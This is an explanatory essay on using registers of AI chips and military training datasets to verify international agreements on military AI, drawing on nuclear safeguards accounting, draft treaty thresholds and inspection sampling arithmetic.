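# Registering compute and military datasets as a basis for verifying military AI

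## What registration means and why it might support verification

A register is an official record of who holds which items, where and in what quantity, with a new entry whenever an item changes hands. States keep registers of land, ships and firearms. Researchers have proposed registers for computing power and for the datasets used to train military systems, both of which armed forces and their suppliers need to build AI systems. The purpose would be verification, in which others check whether a state's declarations are true and whether it has kept its promises.

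If two governments agree not to build a certain kind of AI-guided weapon, neither can check the other's compliance by looking at its software. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but a drone that picks its own target can look exactly like one that a pilot steers by remote control, and the only difference may be a software update. The proposals therefore check what went into a system instead of the finished system. Nuclear inspectors similarly concentrate on uranium and plutonium, because acquiring weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, and design and assembly are simple by comparison (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*).

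### The inputs to military AI

Developing an AI system takes four inputs. Compute is the computing power used to train a model (adjust its internal numbers until it does well on examples) and later to run it. Data are the examples used in training. Algorithms are the model's design and training procedures, which in practice means code and know-how. People are the engineers and, in a military setting, also the analysts who can recognise an armoured vehicle under a camouflage net.

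Military AI development uses these inputs for many kinds of work. At one end are large language models that summarise intelligence reports, draft plans or advise a command staff. Training one from scratch can take thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. A ministry may instead buy a civilian model and adapt it, in which case the specifically military step is small and comes late. At the other end is recognition software that runs on a chip inside a drone and spots a tank against a tree line. Sonar analysis, maintenance forecasts and tools for cyber operations fall in between.

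Compute has two common measures. One is a stock, the number of AI chips that someone holds. An AI chip is a processor specialised for training or running large AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. The other measure is work done, which engineers count in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Multiplication connects the two:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × seconds × share of the peak achieved

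An H100 peaks at roughly 10^15 FLOP per second in the number format most common for training. A thousand of them, running for thirty days at 40 per cent of that peak, perform about 10^24 FLOP. So anyone who knows how many chips an owner has can work out an upper limit on how much the owner could have computed in a month, but can't tell from that number what the computation was for.

Most proposals start with compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives five reasons. The most capable models need compute, in amounts that have roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large-scale training takes place in large data centres, which outsiders can detect. Chips are physical, so a seller or government can withhold them. Their number and speed can be measured. Finally, the supply chain depends on a few companies at key stages,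 and one manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips. The Board adds that chips are also contested because they can be withheld, and some countries already restrict their export. The brief covers the most capable general-purpose models and discusses military use mainly as one application that parties might want to check.

Data have almost none of these properties. Copying a dataset costs almost nothing, and the copy can cross a border as a file transfer. Two offices can hold the same ten million labelled images, with nothing in either copy to show that the other exists. Data also have no obvious unit to count. An hour of drone video could count as one item, as a hundred thousand frames, or as however many vehicles an analyst has marked in it, and compressing the files changes their size while the content stays much the same. Anyone with a camera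 can produce data, whereas chips come from a handful of factories. Algorithms are just as easy to copy as data, and people carry much of what they know in their heads.

Data still attract interest because their content suggests what they are for. A military dataset is data that someone collected, labelled or selected to train or test AI for military tasks. A rack of chips could be used for weather forecasting or a chatbot, but a collection of submarine recordings or overhead images of tanks has fewer plausible civilian uses.

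### One shipment of chips

Tracking, registering, licensing, declaring and verifying are different activities, but they are easy to confuse. The differences are easier to see in an example where a manufacturer sells 1,000 H100s to a company that runs a data centre abroad.

Under licensing, possession, transfer or use depends on prior consent. For example, a seller of chips asks its government for permission before shipping them. A government can also require consent at other points. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which developers would give notice before training a highly capable model, and companies that rent out compute would check for that notice before granting access. The Board suggests this scheme could grow into a licensing system for developers.

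Registering the chips means that when they arrive, an official records the company's name, the address and the quantity, 1,000. Whoever designs the register must decide how much more each entry should hold, such as the model or serial number of each chip.

Eight months later, the company sells 300 of the chips to a contractor of the local defence ministry. Tracking means following those 300 chips to their new owner, through sales reports or signals from the chips themselves. It is meant to keep the register accurate, because otherwise the company's entry would still list 1,000 chips.

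Suppose a company states in writing at the end of the year that it holds 700 chips and uses them for commercial cloud services. That statement is a declaration, and so is one that its government makes for every company on its territory. Officials can build a register from declarations, or from the manufacturer's sales records without asking the holder anything.

Verification begins when someone other than the holder checks the declaration. An inspector visits the data centre, counts the chips, and compares the count and some of the serial numbers with what was declared.

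A government can do one of these things well and neglect the others. It might license every chip export but not know where the chips are a year later. Or it might keep a flawless register for its own use, but a rival government with no access to the buildings would still have no reason to trust it.

### How arms control uses declarations

Several of the main arms control treaties rely on declarations, in which a state reports what it has and the other parties focus on checking the report. Baker argues that reporting helps even when the state lies, because a state that has to report in detail also has to lie in detail. For example, if Russia lists the number of intercontinental missiles at each base, a visit to one base can expose a false entry, whereas a sceptic would need to know about many bases to refute a national total.

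A state that lies about its activities may also contradict itself. Syria bought large quantities of the mineral barite and told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, that it was for shielding radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed the intended use as acid filtration.

Nuclear material accounting is the most developed practice of this kind. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material. Each plant keeps accounts for one or more areas, and at the end of a period the staff close the books much as a shopkeeper does at a stocktaking. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for*, a glossary entry, gives the equation:

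MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the start of the period, X the total that came in, Y the total that went out, and PE the physical inventory at the end. The bracketed terms give the book inventory, the amount that should be there. MUF, or "material unaccounted for", is the book inventory minus the physical inventory at the end. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, calls the same quantity "inventory difference".

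The meaning of a non-zero figure for material unaccounted for (MUF) depends on the material. Powders and solutions need weighing and chemical analysis, and every measurement carries some error, so accountants use statistical tests to judge whether a gap is larger than error alone would produce. Separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, need only counting. Their MUF should be zero, as the U.S. Department of Energy notes, and any other figure points to a problem to investigate, which may be only a clerical mistake.

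AI chips can be counted as individual items. If a data centre starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 2,400 and ships out 400, its records should show 12,000. If inspectors count only 11,950, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 50 chips. A technician may have thrown away 50 burned-out chips without recording it, or the chips may be in an undeclared building. Inspectors can't tell which from the calculation, but they know to ask the operator what happened to 50 chips. Datasets are harder to track this way because an office that sends out a copy still has as much data as before, so there is no removal to subtract.

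Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for an AI counterpart to each of 24 IAEA tools. One is the physical inventory listing, in which a plant itemises the type, quantity, form and exact location of its nuclear material, along with any changes since the last report. The IAEA then compares the listing with what its inspectors find on site. Krawec's counterpart is a confidential hardware inventory report for data centres, which would cover chips, servers, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now because no central body has the power to demand one.

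The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, exchanged declarations about the weapons themselves. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, START I of 1991 and New START of 2010, each side told the other where its missiles and other treaty-limited delivery vehicles were, gave their dimensions and reported when it destroyed one. Inspectors then visited the declared sites under annual quotas, which ranged from 10 to 28 inspections across the treaties, and mostly did simple checks such as counting and measuring lengths. They had no right to search for secret sites. To find those, each side relied on its own satellites, sensors and intelligence, known as national technical means, which need no cooperation from the other side. The first agreements, in 1972, relied on these means alone because Soviet negotiators feared that inspectors would spy. The first treaty with inspections came fifteen years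 later. These arrangements can also lapse, as when Russia suspended its participation in New START during its invasion of Ukraine.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer parallel to AI because many of the substances it covers have ordinary industrial uses. Member states must declare any chemical weapons and weapons plants they have, and report each year on civilian factories that handle listed chemicals above set quantities. Inspectors visit declared sites, and a member that suspects another of hiding something can request a "challenge inspection" at a site of its choosing.

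The UN Register of Conventional Arms is much less demanding for governments. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Military confidence building measures*, the General Assembly created the Register in 1991 so that states could report their arms imports and exports, which helps others see whether a state is building up an excessive or destabilising stock. It is a confidence-building measure, meaning a voluntary step that reduces suspicion without limiting arms. No inspectors check the reports, but outsiders can compare the seller's entry with the buyer's and learn something from a mismatch. The Register mainly covers transfers, which are X and Y in the accounting equation, so a reader who wants to know how many tanks a country has must find PB elsewhere.

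### Correct and complete

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing that belongs in it. An inspector can test correctness by visiting the listed addresses and counting what is there. Completeness is harder to test because someone has to look at places that are not on the list, and a country has many of them.

Iraq before 1991 is the standard example of the difference. It had accepted IAEA inspection, and inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material at its declared sites. Baker finds no case in which any state tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under these safeguards. Iraq did plan a diversion after the international reaction to its invasion of Kuwait, but abandoned the plan when bombing destroyed other equipment it needed. Iraq's declarations were largely accurate, but they omitted a secret weapons programme,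 which it ran partly in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. Outsiders discovered how far the programme had got only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in the Gulf War.

Baker collects several explanations for why a system with so much inspection left this gap. They come from experts on the negotiations of the early 1970s, who Baker warns offer little evidence for them. Negotiators apparently expected intelligence agencies to spot secret plants and report them. They also thought that most states could not master the whole chain of nuclear production alone, and they considered far-reaching access for inspectors politically impossible. The legal text was less of an obstacle than people later assumed. Its drafters had rejected a proposal to confine inspection to material that the state reported, and the IAEA states in its safeguards glossary that the agreements cover more than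 declared material. For two decades the agency had a broad legal mandate but few tools for exercising it, and it habitually inspected only what states declared.

After Iraq the agency set out to verify, in the words of its glossary, "not only the correctness but also the completeness" of declarations. This work led in 1997 to a model Additional Protocol. States that choose to adopt it must report on more sites, including factories that make centrifuges, and give inspectors access to a much wider range of places, generally at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces with a cloth and have a laboratory check it for stray particles of nuclear material.

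Checking that a state has declared everything has remained slower than checking what it has declared. Baker concludes that the IAEA still learns of suspect sites mainly through tips from national intelligence agencies. The agency reported that, for 2021, its evaluation of possible undeclared material and activities was still under way in 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. But checks on declared material sometimes expose omissions. The agency's first inspections in North Korea showed that the state had processed more plutonium than it had admitted.

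In the example of the 1,000 chips, an inspector who counts 700 at the company's data centre confirms that one entry in the register is correct. To establish that the register is complete, the inspector would also need to find out whether it lists the other 300 chips and whether the owner has an undeclared second data centre.

### What the nuclear record suggests for AI

Baker, who did most of this study as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, tries to draw lessons for AI from this history. The study covers three families of agreement: treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, US–Soviet and US–Russian arms limits, and bans on nuclear tests. In each family, the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failure, though weaker predecessors did fail. This record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the strongest systems have faced at most a few known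 attempts at serious cheating and so are largely untested. Baker also acknowledges that a well-kept secret would not show up in public sources.

On AI, Baker arrives at "qualified optimism", and the qualification carries a lot of weight. The claim concerns rules on training large models with industrial numbers of specialised chips, and it assumes that mechanisms built into the chips would help to show compliance. With preparation, Baker argues, the main obstacles would shrink to ones that states have already overcome in the nuclear case:

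- Secrecy is one obstacle. Nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the two superpowers even disclosed their nuclear bases to each other. Under New START, crews put soft covers over warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design.
- Cost is another. Baker's rough calculations put the direct cost of inspecting data centres at or below what states accept for nuclear safeguards, on which the IAEA spent about $150 million in 2022.
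- There is also the lack of legal precedent. The IAEA started with research reactors, moved on to all declared facilities and took on undeclared ones only after Iraq.

To prepare, engineers would have to develop ways to check chips without exposing the owner's secrets, at an acceptable price, and governments would have to set up a first, incomplete system that they could extend quickly when the political will appeared. Baker also sketches a treaty under which every advanced AI chip would carry a unique identifier, states would report each chip's location and specifications, and data-centre chips could be kept only in certain kinds of facility. The sketch is meant to show that such accounting is feasible, and Baker says it is not a policy recommendation.

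The analogy with nuclear verification fails in several places, most of which Baker lists. Governments negotiated nuclear verification after seeing what the weapons could do, while some of the risks of AI are still speculative, so they will probably accept less intrusion. Uranium enrichment scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can collect by swabbing surfaces, but a data centre leaves no comparable trace. The most serious difference is that nuclear inspectors check whether uranium is still where it should be, and have never had to establish what a piece of information technology was doing. A chip that has stayed in its rack all year may have been used for cancer research or for target recognition, and nuclear verification offers no method for telling which. However, chip production is far more concentrated than the supply of uranium, which helps with verifying AI. Baker leaves open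 how many sites inspectors would have to visit, and whether they could do the job without seeing valuable research.

Chips also lack an accepted equivalent of the IAEA's "significant quantity", its estimate of the nuclear material needed for one weapon, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. Inspectors use that quantity to determine how small a loss they must be able to detect. It would be hard to choose a figure for chips that suited both a language model for command staff and the software in a drone, and Baker's analysis covers only AI development at data-centre scale.

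### The argument in five premises

The case for registration is easier to examine as an argument with separate premises. Its conclusion is that a register of some input, compute or military datasets, would let states judge whether others are keeping their promises about military AI. To get there, one has to accept the following:

1. The military AI of concern needs the input. If a state can build the system it has promised not to build with very little of the input, or with a substitute, then a register of that input has little bearing on the promise.
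2. Officials can identify the input and count it. They need a definition that separates what belongs in the register from what does not, and a unit in which two people counting the same holdings would get the same answer.
3. Verifiers can show that the register is correct and complete. Iraq's declarations would have passed the first half of this test.
4. Verifiers can link holdings to use. A promise about military AI concerns what people do with chips and data, and a register lists what they have.
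5. States will accept the disclosure. The entries, and the checks on them, would reveal things about armed forces and companies that both would prefer to keep to themselves.

The premises are independent enough that compute might satisfy one that datasets fail, and vice versa. How much each premise matters depends on what a state wants from the register. A state that wants to catch a determined cheat needs all five. One that only wants an early sign that a neighbour's capacity is growing fast doesn't need the fourth to hold as fully, because the number of chips limits total computation whatever the chips are doing. States that want only a modest reduction in suspicion can also relax the third and publish figures that nobody inspects, as they have done with tanks and aircraft since the 1990s.

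## What a register of AI chips would record

AI chips are easier to count than most things that governments regulate. Few companies make them, and owners tend to keep track of them because they are expensive (a single H100 cost roughly $30,000 in 2025). So compute has a good chance of meeting the second premise, that officials can identify the input and agree on how much of it someone holds. Officials would have more difficulty deciding which processors belong in the register, how to add up chips of different speeds, and which holdings are too small to register.

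### One chip from factory to scrapyard

An H100 starts as a piece of silicon in a TSMC factory in Taiwan. Other firms supply its memory. After packaging and testing, it goes into a server, usually with seven other H100s.

Each entry in the register would first need an identifier for the chip. According to an article in the magazine Asterisk, manufacturers already tag advanced AI chips with unique numbers that are relatively hard to remove, so officials could start from those. But Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that basic serial numbers would not be secure against an adversary. A secret key inside the chip, or a fingerprint taken from the tiny manufacturing differences between chips, would be harder to fake. The entry would also give the chip's model and peak speed, because a count of chips is a poor measure of computing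 power if some are ten times faster than others.

The record has to begin at the factory, because one that began with the first sale would miss every chip that a company designs for its own use, such as Google's TPUs. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studied a possible American register before the 2024 election, found that most designers other than Nvidia and AMD kept their chips and sold cloud access to them.

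The most detailed specification so far is in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research organisation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* for a coalition led by the United States and China, and they acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, so it deals with military AI only in passing. Monitors would follow each new chip from fabrication through packaging, testing and sale to its installation in a declared building.

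Once a chip is in a data centre, the register needs to record its owner, operator and address. An investment fund may own the chip while a cloud company runs it in a rented hall. A defence ministry may then lease it for an afternoon or for three years. Logging every hourly rental would be impractical, but a register without the long leases would list the cloud company even when the actual user is an army. The draft treaty requires the location, type, quantity, serial numbers where available, and connections between chips, but its list of required fields does not mention the owner or the user.

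The register would record the connections between chips because chips can train a large model together only if data moves quickly between them. The draft treats chips as one cluster if they share a site, if the links between their servers total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work on the same job over a network. Without a record of connections, two halls joined by fast fibre would look like two small, unrelated holdings.

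The buyer and seller should both confirm each transfer of chips. A seller who could update the register alone might report a fake sale and keep the chips. The draft treaty requires 14 days' notice of any transfer and approval from its technical body, and inspectors may observe the transfer.

Repairs are easy to overlook. A data centre that returns a faulty chip may get back a different one with a different number, while the original is repaired and sent to another customer. The draft therefore treats a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, and its entry closes only when someone files the certificate. Owners may not salvage parts without permission. The draft also suggests that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that nobody repairs them for an undeclared site.

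### Who would report, and to whom

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, a doctoral researcher at Harvard, proposed a directory of chip owners as part of a scheme for checking compliance with rules on large training runs. Chips would also save snapshots of their work for inspectors. The same year, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed a register with the narrower purpose of catching chips smuggled to China. Later proposals differ mainly in who has to file the entries.

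In one version of the register, proposed by Belfield (2024) in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer of a chip from fabrication to destruction. The register would be the first phase of a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members of the agreement would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that follow agreed safeguards on AI development. Belfield thinks that, as a minimum, reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough. These companies include the main designer, the main manufacturer and several of the largest buyers, so their reports would cover a lot of chips. They would not cover a defence contractor that buys 300 chips second-hand from a smaller cloud company, unless the smaller company reported too. The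 second phase would add a chain of custody, a paper trail that makes the last recorded holder responsible if a chip turns up somewhere it should not be.

Under the system Scher and Thiergart describe, chip owners or data-centre operators would have to register their chips and the location with a central regulator, and each sale would require an update. They rate this as highly feasible within a year, assuming governments care about the problem as much as the United States cared about terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They report low confidence in most of their feasibility estimates.

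Under the draft treaty, each government would have 120 days to find its clusters, move them into declared facilities where necessary, and submit a register to the treaty's technical body. It would then send an updated version at least every 90 days. Private owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. The technical body would answer to an executive council initially made up of the United States and China, each with a veto.

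Another proposal is for an international non-profit body to take reports from manufacturers and publish the register by default. To encourage registration, the manufacturer would pay a deposit of perhaps 5 per cent of the chip's price, which would be refunded in instalments to the registered owner. A buyer who stayed off the register would lose the refund, and officials would know from the unclaimed deposit which chip to look for.

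Each source has a different weakness. A manufacturer knows what it made but not where a chip goes after the sale. The holder knows where the chip is but may have a reason to lie. A government can compel both to report, but it is also the party that others suspect in an arms control agreement. A register that drew on all three would let officials compare the entries, much as outsiders compare importers' and exporters' reports in the UN arms register.

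A country's legal reach limits what it can collect. Convergence Analysis thought the United States could register newly made chips by dealing with two or three companies, since Nvidia and AMD then sold more than 95 per cent of high-end AI chips. Requiring reports of later transfers would be much harder, because the United States had no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale between them. It would have to extend the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies US export law to some goods made abroad with American technology, and threaten to cut off companies that refused. The group expected allies to object.

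### Which processors count, and in what unit

No sharp line separates AI chips from other processors. Scher and Thiergart borrow the criteria in US export rules, which are total performance, performance density and whether the maker markets the chip for data centres. Such rules give designers a reason to work around them, and Nvidia has already built chips, including the H800 and H20, to fit within American limits. If someone found an efficient way to pool thousands of gaming cards for training, the register would also have to cover consumer hardware, which would considerably reduce privacy.

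For now, AI chips are fairly distinct from other chips. They have a large amount of very fast memory and circuits specialised for multiplying matrices, the main operation in training. Belfield cites an estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. Restricting a register to these would keep it small, but chips would drop out of it as newer ones overtook them, and an army doesn't need the newest chips to train a model that recognises vehicles.

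To add up different chips, officials need a common unit. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), the peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

TPP = 990 × 16 = 15,840

The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, and the product stays the same. A manufacturer therefore can't change a chip's rating by quoting its speed in another format. Scher and colleagues call a product of 15,840 one "H100-equivalent". A chip with a third of that performance counts as a third, so 48 of them equal 16 H100s. Two inspectors with the same list of models would reach the same total, as the second premise requires. The unit leaves out memory and other features that affect how useful a chip is, though Scher and colleagues think these matter less than raw speed.

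### The smallest holding worth recording

A register of every AI chip would include those owned by students and small laboratories. The draft treaty sets its limit at clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. An owner with two eight-chip H100 servers is not covered, but adding a third server would mean all 24 chips are covered.

Scher and colleagues chose the figure by calculating how fast clusters of various sizes could reach two limits in their treaty. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval, and runs above 10^24 would be illegal. They also estimated how long officials would need to find and register existing clusters of each size.

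| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | under 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | under 3 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | never |

The times assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the chip's peak speed, which the paper describes as realistic but optimistic. With 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent of peak, 1,000 chips would need a month to reach 10^24 FLOP instead of twelve days. Under either assumption, someone with 16 chips can pass the lower limit within weeks without appearing in the register, but would need years to reach the upper one.

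The limit is also a compromise, because smaller clusters are harder for officials to find. The paper describes clusters of 100,000 chips as easy to locate and clusters of 10,000 as probably easy too. It treats 1,000 as uncertain and expects the search to become quite difficult below 100. It describes 16 as challenging but leaves open lowering the limit to 8.

A state could get around any such limit by splitting a large holding into small ones. Training used to work well only when the chips were close together, but Google has trained its Gemini models across several data centres. Scher and Thiergart describe a state that spreads 100,000 chips over 20 sites of 5,000 each. They argue that a government set on cheating would pay for the split even if it made training 30 per cent more expensive. A register meant to detect a 100,000-chip project therefore has to include much smaller holdings.

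A limit of 16 chips makes splitting much harder but doesn't rule it out. A hundred offices with 16 chips each would hold 1,600 unregistered chips. The draft forbids owners to network such holdings or rotate them between sites, but officials couldn't detect violations from the register alone. The draft considers registering every chip and every sale but rejects the idea, on the grounds that there should be few loose chips once the clusters are on record. It asks governments only to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales.

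Any fixed limit also becomes less restrictive over time. Better training methods have cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by about a factor of three each year. If that continues, two years from now 16 chips will be enough for training that takes 144 today. The draft lets the head of its technical body lower the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it.

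These numbers were set with general-purpose models in mind. A model that picks out vehicles in drone footage can be far smaller than a chatbot, and a team could train one on a single server. Any limit low enough to cover that work would also cover universities.

### Registering buildings as well as chips

Scher and Thiergart also consider a register of data centres, including ones with no AI chips today that an owner could convert. They suggest a possible cut-off of one megawatt of power consumption, enough for about 1,000 H100s once servers and cooling are added to the 700 watts each chip uses. They estimate that between several thousand and tens of thousands of sites would qualify. By comparison, the IAEA monitors a little over 700 declared nuclear facilities. Raising the cut-off to 10 megawatts would leave about 500 sites, but a site just below it could hold nearly 10,000 chips unregistered.

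Most of the buildings on a register of data centres would not be used mainly for AI. In 2024 more than 80 per cent of the electricity used in data centres went to other work. Some of the larger sites also run classified government networks, and a state would resist inspection there even if the building contained no AI chips. For these reasons Scher and Thiergart would put most of the effort into tracking chips. The list of buildings is still useful for checking chip declarations, since it could reveal a site that draws six megawatts but has only 200 declared chips, which would need far less power.

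### A balance with 400 chips missing

Suppose a company starts the year with 40,000 H100s. It receives 12,000 more and removes 3,000, and at the end of the year inspectors count 48,600. The equation from nuclear accounting gives:

MUF = (40,000 + 12,000 − 3,000) − 48,600 = 400

The books show 49,000 chips, so 0.8 per cent are unaccounted for. A bookkeeper might be pleased with that. Since chips are separate items, however, the figure should be zero, and there are several innocent ways for it to reach 400:

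- Fifty servers with eight chips each are still at customs, and the accounts department entered them on the day it paid the invoice.
- Technicians sent faulty chips back to the manufacturer over the course of the year and nobody recorded them as removals.
- A clerk entered a delivery twice.
- Inspectors missed a storeroom of spares, or counted one hall before a move and another hall after it.

Identifiers help to tell these apart. Serial numbers give inspectors a list of the 400 missing chips. If all of them came in one delivery, inspectors would check with customs first. Failed chips would instead be scattered across many deliveries and would have left repair tickets. Serial numbers would also reveal if the owner had replaced 400 H100s with older cards, which a plain count would miss because the total would be correct and the MUF zero.

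The 3,000 removals need checking too. If the company sold the chips, they should appear in someone else's entry, and if it scrapped them, there should be 3,000 destruction certificates. Similarly, the number of chips ever made worldwide, minus the number destroyed, should equal the number that owners hold. Factory records supply the first number, so verifiers can test whether the register is complete as well as correct. But chips lawfully sold to an owner below the limit drop out of the register. If a thousand such buyers held 16 chips each, 16,000 chips would be missing from it, and verifiers could not tell from the totals whether a smuggler had them instead.

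### How many missing chips would matter

Nuclear inspectors know how worried to be about a gap because they can compare it with the significant quantity, roughly one bomb's worth of material. For chips, one could work backwards from the model that a state has promised not to train:

number of chips = forbidden FLOP ÷ (useful FLOP per second per chip × seconds available)

If each H100 delivers about 10^15 useful FLOP per second, as the draft treaty assumes, a cheat would need 386 chips to reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 30 days, so the missing 400 would be enough.

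The formula gives very different results for other promises. A cheat who can wait a year needs only 32 chips. Some governments have used 10^26 FLOP as the threshold for giving a model extra scrutiny, and reaching it in 90 days takes almost 13,000 chips. A run of 10^22 FLOP in a month takes only four. A negotiator would have to specify which model is dangerous and how much warning the other side needs before anyone could set a limit on missing chips.

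A significant quantity is simpler to set for plutonium because a bomb uses it up. The 386 chips could be used for another run after the month ended, so a small theft that goes unnoticed for years could matter more than a large one that inspectors discover in a week. The number of chips needed also falls as training methods improve. If efficiency triples each year, it falls from 386 to 129 after one year and 43 after two. An agreement could set a significant quantity for chips, but it would need a schedule for revising it.

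### Chips that were sold before the register began

A new register would initially be missing many existing chips. Scher and Thiergart wrote in late 2024 that millions of relevant chips already existed and that, as far as they knew, nobody had tracked them centrally. Manufacturers and server companies have sales records, which would show the first buyer of most chips. Records are poorer for resales and poorest for smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s had been smuggled into China by late 2025. Even the lower figure is about 260 times the 386 chips in the calculation above.

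One response to unmonitored chips is to wait, since chips stay useful for only a few years and production has grown so fast that new chips soon outnumber old ones. Belfield argues that this makes the most advanced chips hard to stockpile, because companies must keep buying new ones to stay competitive. Waiting works if the worry is about who leads the field. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. They seem right on this point, because training a particular military model on five-year-old chips would still break a promise not to train it.

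The treaty text gives states 120 days to locate and register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, but doing so for clusters of 16 to 100 chips could take up to two years, according to the accompanying plan. The early registers would therefore be fairly reliable for large data centres but would depend on owners' honesty for small ones. Under the plan, governments could encourage honesty by buying chips outright or offering cheap electricity to owners who move them into monitored buildings.

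### Chips from other supply chains

Five of Belfield's six reporting companies are American and one is Taiwanese. The draft treaty's plan has a wider list of manufacturers, which includes AMD, Intel, smaller designers such as Cerebras and Groq, and China's Huawei. Most of these could be added to a Western register by changing a regulation, but Huawei would report only if Beijing told it to. Belfield thinks an agency of US allies without China is more likely. Its register would list the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought lawfully and some that investigators traced, but would have no figures from Chinese factories.

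The gap may widen because, as Belfield acknowledges, restricting chips gives the countries cut off from them a reason to build their own. Belfield judged in 2024 that such efforts were years if not decades from success, but a year later Scher and colleagues noted that China's emerging supply chain already produced some notable AI chips. Their proposed agreement would make China a founding party, put its factories under the same monitoring as TSMC's, and require any plant that monitors could not track to stop making AI chips. An agreement that includes China is the kind that matters for military AI, since a register without China would leave out the military that Washington most wants to know about.

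### Chips in military hands

The draft treaty does not exempt armed forces from registration. A military data centre with more than 16 H100-equivalents would be registered with its location and serial numbers, even if it were used only for weather forecasting. At sensitive sites, however, foreign inspectors would have less physical access and rely more on automated monitoring of what the chips are doing. Scher and colleagues expect that some militaries and intelligence agencies will want no monitoring at all, and they admit that different rules for different sites could look unfair. Scher and Thiergart advise governments not to put AI data centres inside sensitive military facilities, because that would make verification much harder. Governments may not follow this advice, since a ministry with secrets to protect has good reason to put its data centres there.

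The draft defines AI chips broadly enough to include the small processors that drones use to recognise targets, and it counts all chips at one site together. If each processor were a fiftieth as fast as an H100, a warehouse with 1,000 drones would contain the equivalent of 20 H100s and have to register as a cluster. Negotiators would probably exempt these processors, since parked drones aren't used to train large models. The register would then cover the data centre where an army trained its targeting software but not the drones that run it.

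## How the entries in a chip register could be checked

A finished register might list 100,000 AI chips at 20 addresses in one country. The third premise requires verifiers to show that the register is both correct and complete. Correctness is easier to check, since verifiers know where to look.

### Inspectors in the data centre

Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech method that governments could start using immediately. International inspectors visit each data centre, count the chips and install security cameras. The cameras mainly ensure that declared chips stay in the building, since a count is only valid for the day it is done. Inspectors need permission to enter but no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart argue that generous access can often make up for technical tools that don't exist yet.

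Counting everything takes a long time. If an inspector needs five minutes to find a server and read one chip's serial number, 100,000 chips take about 8,300 hours, or a full working year for four people. A random sample is far quicker. Say 1,000 of the registered chips are absent. The first chip that an inspector picks at random has a 99 per cent chance of being present, and the chance that every one of n picks is present is very close to:

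chance of missing the problem = 0.99^n

For 300 checks this comes to 0.049, so the inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one absent chip. On average they would find three. At five minutes each, the checks take 25 hours.

The number of checks needed depends on how small a share of missing chips the inspectors want to detect, and hardly at all on the size of the register. In a register of a million chips with 10,000 missing, the same 300 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding a missing chip, because the missing share is still 1 per cent.

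| Absent chips out of 100,000 | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 |
| 1,000 | about 300 |
| 386 | about 770 |
| 100 | about 2,950 |
| 10 | about 25,900 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

In a month, 386 H100s could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. A sample of 770 chips is still manageable. Sampling saves less work when far fewer chips are missing, and an inspector who wants to find a single missing chip may as well count them all.

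If 300 checks find no missing chips, the loss is probably below 1 per cent, but 200 chips could still be gone, since a sample of that size would miss a loss of 200 slightly more than half the time. Finding three chips absent suggests a loss of about 1,000, but the true number could be anywhere between about 200 and 2,900, so a full count would be the sensible next step.

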